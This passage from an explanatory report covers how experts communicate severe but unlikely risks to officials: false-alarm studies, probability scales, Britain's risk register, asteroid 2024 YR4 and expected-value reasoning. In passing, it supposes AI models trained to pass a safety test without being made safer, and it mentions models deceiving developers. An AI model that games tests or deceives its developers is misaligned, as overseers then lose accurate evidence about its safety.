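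The survey also predates the events of 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that three years of prominent extinction warnings had not mobilised the public. But Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026 showed that a message can do poorly in a survey and still spread when an insider delivers it after a real incident.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Weather warnings are the best place to look for a false-alarm effect, because forecasters issue many and soon learn which were wrong. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 per cent more people where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They controlled for other differences between tornadoes and places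 but could not assign false alarms at random.

Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done when they received a warning. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Yet a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how high residents thought it was, so they were not simply counting false alarms and adjusting their trust to match.

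In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied residents of the Carolinas who received evacuation orders for two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. The first was a false alarm, but it had little influence on what most residents did about the second. A single false alarm may do much less harm than years of them.

The more certain a warning was, the more trust the expert who gave it should lose if the disaster doesn't happen. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that an expert is reliable, and that an unreliable expert's warnings never come true. If the expert gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster and none occurs, the official's confidence should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent (0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.95). If the expert had given a 95 per cent chance, it should fall to about 5 per cent (0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 0.525). People who forget the original probability will judge both experts equally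 harshly, which is one reason to worry when a headline presents a possible catastrophe as an expected one.

These studies are only a rough guide to warnings about pandemics or AI. A family in Oklahoma may hear several tornado warnings a year, but a health minister may face one pandemic decision in a career. The minister will probably remember that decision, or have advisers who do, and cannot average it with dozens of others. The World Health Organization may have become reluctant after swine flu, as some observers suspected, but tornado statistics cannot confirm it.

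### From the public to officials

Politicians may respond to messages much as other people do. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists had exaggerated how differently the two groups respond. This is a reason to take the experiments on the public seriously, though they did not all concern warnings of catastrophe.

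Of these findings, the small effects of single words probably carry over best to policymakers. If "crisis" added nothing for 10,527 people in 27 countries, the word is unlikely to transform a civil servant's view of the same evidence. Offering a remedy should also matter to policymakers, and may matter more to them because acting is part of their job.

Findings about the public's trust in messages apply less well to officials. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* reports that 977 people believed statements about hazards more readily than statements about benefits, with an effect of 0.58. Meyer found that officials learn to be more suspicious, so an experiment on the public could overstate how convincing a dire message would be in a ministry.

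A politician who personally takes extinction seriously may still talk about jobs and children because voters prefer those messages, as Trippenbach's ranking shows. The experiments also measure opinions within minutes of a message, whereas officials discuss a warning for months with colleagues, lobbyists and budget staff. The results therefore don't show whether a government will still be funding a programme five years later.

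Testing the language directly on legislators is difficult because there are so few of them. Suppose 50 per cent of politicians who heard a version of ControlAI's pitch with the word "extinction" signed its statement, compared with 40 per cent of those who heard a milder version. A researcher would need about 385 politicians in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. That is about 770 in all, more than the 650 members of the House of Commons. ControlAI's 140 first briefings could have revealed only a very large difference, such as 50 per cent against 25.

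## Ways of communicating a severe but unlikely risk to officials

There are too few legislators to run most experiments on them, but governments and scientific bodies have long used several methods to describe severe but unlikely risks. Most of these methods give officials something more concrete to rely on than the expert's tone, such as a number, a scenario or a date to review the risk.

### Probability words with fixed meanings

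The IPCC and the British and American intelligence services let experts write "unlikely" or "highly likely" but give each phrase a numerical range. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says analysts avoid plain percentages because few of their judgements come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. A fixed scale also discourages them from writing that something "might" happen, which commits them to nothing. Verma, Howgego and Padma listed the IPCC's ranges for SciDev.Net, and a 2015 directive sets the American ones.

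| | IPCC | British intelligence | American intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | Below 33% | About 25–35% | 20–45% |
| "Very" or "highly" unlikely | Below 10% | About 10–20% | 5–20% |
| Lowest phrase | "Exceptionally unlikely", below 1% | "Remote chance", up to about 5% | "Almost no chance", 1–5% |

British analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on how good their information is and how fast the situation is changing. This keeps the size of a risk separate from the strength of the evidence. For example, an analyst could report Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI unchanged, but with low confidence.

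Readers often misunderstand phrases that describe probability. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what the IPCC's probability phrases meant. Only 27 per cent read them as the IPCC intended, rising to 40 per cent when the numbers appeared beside the words, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. People tended to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. The public read "very unlikely" as 41 per cent on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) had more success with a four-phrase scale whose ranges they based on how people already understood the words.

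A phrase can also mislead people who understand roughly what probability it conveys. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents took "unlikely" to mean about 24 per cent and "a small possibility" about 19 per cent. Yet 48 per cent thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22 per cent for "a small possibility". When shown a chart of sea-level projections, 60 per cent matched "unlikely" with a rise that none of the models had produced, but only 11 per cent did so for "a small possibility".

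Juanchich and colleagues suggest that people usually say "unlikely" to contradict somebody who sounds too sure, so the word draws attention to reasons why the event won't happen. They cite an earlier study in which computer-game players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". But in one of their own experiments, with 802 people, the wording did not affect how concerned people felt. A range of 10 to 33 per cent conveyed about as much scientific agreement as "a small probability" did, so an expert can safely use both together.

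These readers were members of the public, but the British officials in the Met Office's workshops also misunderstood "low likelihood". For catastrophes, the scales are least useful at the lowest probabilities, since a "remote chance" in a British assessment may mean one in twenty or one in a million.

### The reasonable worst case and the risk register

Emergency planners need a scenario as well as a probability. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials write a reasonable worst case for each danger in Britain's National Risk Register "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Under Cabinet Office guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and supported by evidence such as intelligence reports, data or historical precedent. Without a common rule, one department might submit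 its best case and another its worst.

More than 100 officials, each responsible for particular risks, write these scenarios, and outside experts and scientific advisers then challenge them, according to the Royal Geographical Society's *Reinsurance approaches to inform the National Security Risk Assessment methodology review*. Planners estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but use two years for deliberate attacks because those threats change faster. They score the impact from 1 to 5 across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy.

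The 2026 register gives a pandemic the highest impact score and a 5 to 25 per cent chance within five years. That is consistent with the 3 per cent annual chance that officials reported to Matt Hancock in 2018, which implies about a 14 per cent chance of at least one pandemic in five years (1 − 0.97⁵).

The register lets officials discuss mass death in the same format as heavy snow, without apocalyptic language. There is less evidence that it changes what they do. *National Security Risk Assessment*, an earlier UK Government fact sheet, warns that higher priority "does not automatically mean greater resources", because some capabilities cost more than others and some already have enough money. This rule is sensible, but it means officials can place a risk at the top of the register without yet committing resources to it.

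Planners can also choose the wrong worst case, as Britain did before COVID-19. After a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering, the government published more of its assessments and began including variations on the worst case that needed different plans, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, complained that the pandemic scenario still looked "anchored to pandemic influenza", with a 2.5 per cent death rate taken from the 2011 flu strategy. It also noted that sudden harms from AI were missing. The 2026 guide classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that the government assesses by another method.

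Human extinction does not fit the risk register, because planners exclude highly unlikely extremes and score impact only up to 5. A disaster that killed everybody would get the same score as one that killed a million people.

### Outcomes without a probability

The IPCC uses the phrase "low-likelihood, high-impact" for outcomes that scientists think are physically possible but whose probability they cannot reliably estimate. Sea-level rise is the standard example. In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It said separately that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists do not know how quickly the ice sheets might break up.

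Stating the larger figure separately keeps it from being hidden by an average. Baylor Fox-Kemper, who coordinated the report's chapter on oceans and sea level, explains in Brown University's *How can climate scientists better communicate risk?* (2023) that scientists usually judge uncertainty by how much their models disagree, but the models may all handle the same process badly. A city that expects a rise of about 1 metre and builds a 1.25-metre seawall will have wasted its money if the sea rises by 2 metres.

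Fox-Kemper and his colleagues reviewed the language and graphics in IPCC reports from 1990 to 2021. They concluded that the reports had often oversimplified this kind of uncertainty or presented it confusingly, which could lead policymakers to underestimate the danger. They found the recent reports better, but they did not study how readers responded, so nobody yet knows whether the newer format leads to better decisions.

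"Cannot be ruled out" has the same weakness as "possible" had in 1976, since an official can treat it as a reason to do nothing or to do everything. Planners can still test a plan against an outcome described this way. For example, a city could build a wall for a 1-metre sea-level rise on foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall. It would only need to decide now whether the stronger foundations were worth their price, and could wait for better evidence before paying to raise the wall.

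### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. To explain the risk to the public, they use NASA's *Torino Scale*, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do. The scale also includes the response that each level deserves. At level 3, an asteroid has at least a 1 per cent chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. According to the description of that level, new observations will most likely bring the rating down to 0, and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away.

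An earlier version of the asteroid impact scale described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". Critics said this was scaring people, so astronomers changed the wording to "meriting attention by astronomers", according to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* (2005). They did not change the calculations. Space.com's *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* reported that other critics thought asteroid risks were too complex and variable to convey with one number and a colour.

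The scale had its most public test in 2025, with the asteroid 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile had found the asteroid, about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. A month later its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 per cent, which put it at level 3. NASA's estimate reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February, then fell to 1.5 per cent the next day and to 0.004 per cent by 24 February, according to Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?*.

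It is normal for the estimated chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth to rise and then collapse, and this does not mean that anyone made a mistake. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long, with every position equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1 per cent of the line, and the chance of a collision is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. If further observations shorten the line so that it no longer reaches the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

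Governments had agreed in advance what a 1 per cent chance of impact would trigger. The International Asteroid Warning Network notified the United Nations, which told its member states on 30 January. At the same threshold, a group of space agencies could begin planning a mission to the asteroid. They met on 5 February, decided it was too early, and agreed to reconsider around the end of April, when telescopes would be losing sight of the asteroid. President Ford's swine flu programme had neither a trigger for vaccination nor a date for review.

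In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Borzych (2025) calls communication about the asteroid's risk generally a success. Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, interviewed 36 specialists and found that most news reports gave the small probability accurately, though one newspaper redrew a map of the possible impact zone so that it crossed the wrong countries. He was reviewing the response for the NASA office that had coordinated it, and he looked at news coverage rather than public trust. Reporters kept asking why the probability had changed, and The Independent noted that experts have wondered for decades whether working out the odds in public is the best approach.

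The alert also took time away from other work. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* quotes Kathryn Kumamoto, a planetary defence specialist, saying the alert "easily overwhelmed everything else that we were doing". Two new observatories should find about ten times as many nearby asteroids as astronomers find now, so such alerts will probably become more frequent.

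Other fields can copy the agreed triggers more easily than the Torino scale itself, because the scale's levels are based on an object's measured positions. A similar scale for AI extinction would turn personal judgements into an official-looking number.

### Saying in advance what would change the estimate

Davide Farnocchia, who calculates asteroid orbits for NASA, prepared officials for changes in the odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. In *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), he told the warning network on 4 February that the probability would likely drop below 0.1 per cent but might first pass 20 per cent. To make this forecast, he took possible orbits that fitted the existing data, simulated the observations telescopes would make of each, and recalculated the odds.

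A consistent estimate must equal the average of the estimates that might replace it, weighted by how likely each one is. If the estimated chance of impact is 2 per cent today, the chance that it will rise to 20 per cent is at most one in ten, because 0.1 × 20 per cent is 2 per cent. Even then, the estimate would have to fall to zero in the other nine cases. An official who knows this can take a rise seriously without expecting it to continue.

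Borzych reports that the forecasts helped NASA's planetary defence office advise the agency's leaders. By the summer of 2025 the asteroid had about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon, and astronomers knew that new observations could change this figure. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the asteroid would pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. They also ruled out any collision with the Earth for the next 100 years.

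Experts find it harder to commit in advance to revising an estimate when they don't know which evidence will arrive or how much it should count. An AI researcher might promise to lower an estimate if models pass a particular test, but a company could then train its models to pass that test without making them safer. Using several tests, and keeping some of them from developers until the last moment, would make this harder. If the agreed evidence arrives and the expert doesn't revise the estimate, officials have good reason to stop listening.

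### Showing where experts disagree

Three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency and an Italian group, independently calculated the asteroid's odds of hitting Earth. At the peak, their estimates were 3.1, 2.8 and 2.3 per cent. They compared their data and checked why the results differed, but kept their own methods. They also agreed that their estimates should all cross 1 per cent at the same time, so that governments would not get an alert from one centre and none from another. This avoided confusion but hid a small disagreement for a few days.

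When experts disagree widely about a risk, an average of their estimates can be useless. If one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, the average is 10.5 per cent, which neither believes. It is more useful to tell a minister why they disagree. If they disagree about whether developers could detect a deceptive model, the government can fund research on that question.

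No study has tested whether officials decide better after seeing such a disagreement, and the disagreement can be misused. Juanchich and colleagues note that climate misinformation uses scientific uncertainty to suggest that scientists disagree. A politician can also pick whichever expert gives the most convenient number. Experts can make this harder by first stating what they all accept. In 1976, Ford's advisers could have begun by telling him that nearly all of them thought a pandemic unlikely.

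### Attaching a request

In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes advise researchers to bring concrete proposals that governments can carry out within existing policy. They describe how colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk approached negotiations on the treaty that bans biological weapons. The researchers identified a weakness in the process and asked a specialist what the negotiators could realistically achieve. They then held a workshop where each participant spoke for five minutes, and wrote a separate version of the results for each audience.

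This advice comes mainly from the centre's staff, who had reason to judge their own methods favourably. But it fits other evidence. Fear appeals work better when they include a remedy, and ControlAI's briefers learned to mention the next step early. Wiener's second California bill, which became law, also required less than his first.

Officials can grant a small request instead of the one that matters, as may have happened when Nordic governments responded to the letter about the Atlantic circulation by holding a workshop. An expert who asks for something small should therefore also say how much of the danger would remain.

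### What a warning is worth in money

Suppose a country has a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that would cost £500 billion. The average loss is 0.01 × £500 billion, or £5 billion a year. A measure that halves the chance would save an average of £2.5 billion a year, so it is worth paying up to that amount each year for the measure.

If the true chance could be ten times lower or ten times higher, the answer changes by the same factor:

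| Annual chance of disaster | Average yearly loss | Most it is worth paying each year to halve the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £0.5 billion | £0.25 billion |
| 1% | £5 billion | £2.5 billion |
| 10% | £50 billion | £25 billion |

A measure costing £200 million a year is worth buying in every row, so officials can pay for it without settling the argument about probability. For a measure costing £5 billion, they need to decide only whether the chance is above 2 per cent, because half of 2 per cent of £500 billion is £5 billion. That is easier than deciding the exact probability. The phrase "remote chance" would not help them decide, because it could mean a probability above or below 2 per cent.

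An official who thinks the three probabilities equally likely should use their average, 3.7 per cent, rather than the middle row, and pay up to £9.25 billion. Most of that sum comes from the highest estimate, so that estimate deserves the closest scrutiny. The calculation assumes that losing £500 billion at once is no worse than losing £5 billion a hundred times. A government that might not recover from the single loss could reasonably pay more, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires.

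The method fails when the possible loss is infinite, because any chance of it, however small, makes the average loss infinite. A measure that halves the chance leaves the average infinite, so officials cannot use the formula to value that measure or compare it with another. Very large finite losses are also a problem. If an official divides the probability by a thousand, the person giving the warning can multiply the claimed loss by a million, and the average loss still rises. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

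Officials can cap the losses they count, or ignore probabilities below some threshold, as Britain's risk register does in effect. But planners who use a threshold to dismiss dangers one by one can miss a substantial combined risk, because a thousand independent dangers with a chance of one in 100,000 each add up to about 1 per cent. It is safer to ask how each disaster would happen and what evidence supports the estimate. None of this is a reason to dismiss Hubinger's figure, because 10 per cent is not a tiny probability and the deaths of everyone now alive would be a finite loss. Officials would still need to judge whether his estimate is sound.

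### Candour or moderation?

Some advisers think that a frightening estimate is useless if it makes officials stop listening. Rios Rojas and colleagues say that researchers need to be able to frame proposals "in a palatable way". NASA at first made few public statements about the asteroid 2024 YR4, to avoid dramatising a risk that would probably vanish. It also asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might hit. Borzych describes the aim as a balance between unverified information, which can cause alarm, and too little information, which can cause mistrust.

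Others think that experts who soften an honest estimate mislead decision-makers. As astronomers began finding more asteroids, they debated whether to keep possible collisions secret, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union firmly chose openness. In an interview with New Scientist (2025), Richard Binzel, who created the Torino scale, stressed that scientists have a moral responsibility to make sure threats are identified and addressed. Fox-Kemper points out that false alarms waste money and erode public trust, but that people are left unprepared when scientists fail to convey a danger.

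Britain's experience with BSE, or mad cow disease, supports the case for candour. In the early 1990s ministers believed the risk to people was remote and, fearing an overreaction, repeatedly assured the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. Lord Phillips's public inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied, but that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake and the public had felt betrayed.

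The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a warning's tone can change without its numbers changing. Astronomers did this when they replaced "meriting concern" on the Torino scale. But an expert who privately believes in a 10 per cent risk and tells a minister 1 per cent, to sound reasonable, changes the decision. In the example above, the minister would refuse to pay more than £2.5 billion for a measure worth £25 billion, and could not notice the error. Exaggerating a 1 per cent risk misleads the minister just as badly. An expert can also be blunt without being candid, by stating a frightening number without admitting how weak the evidence is, which the minister needs to know too.

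It is harder to judge an expert who fears extinction but talks to officials only about smaller harms, such as cyberattacks. If those harms are enough to justify the proposed measure, an official can make a sound decision without hearing about extinction. If only the risk of extinction justifies it, an official who agrees to the measure won't know the main reason for it, and may drop it once the costs become clear.
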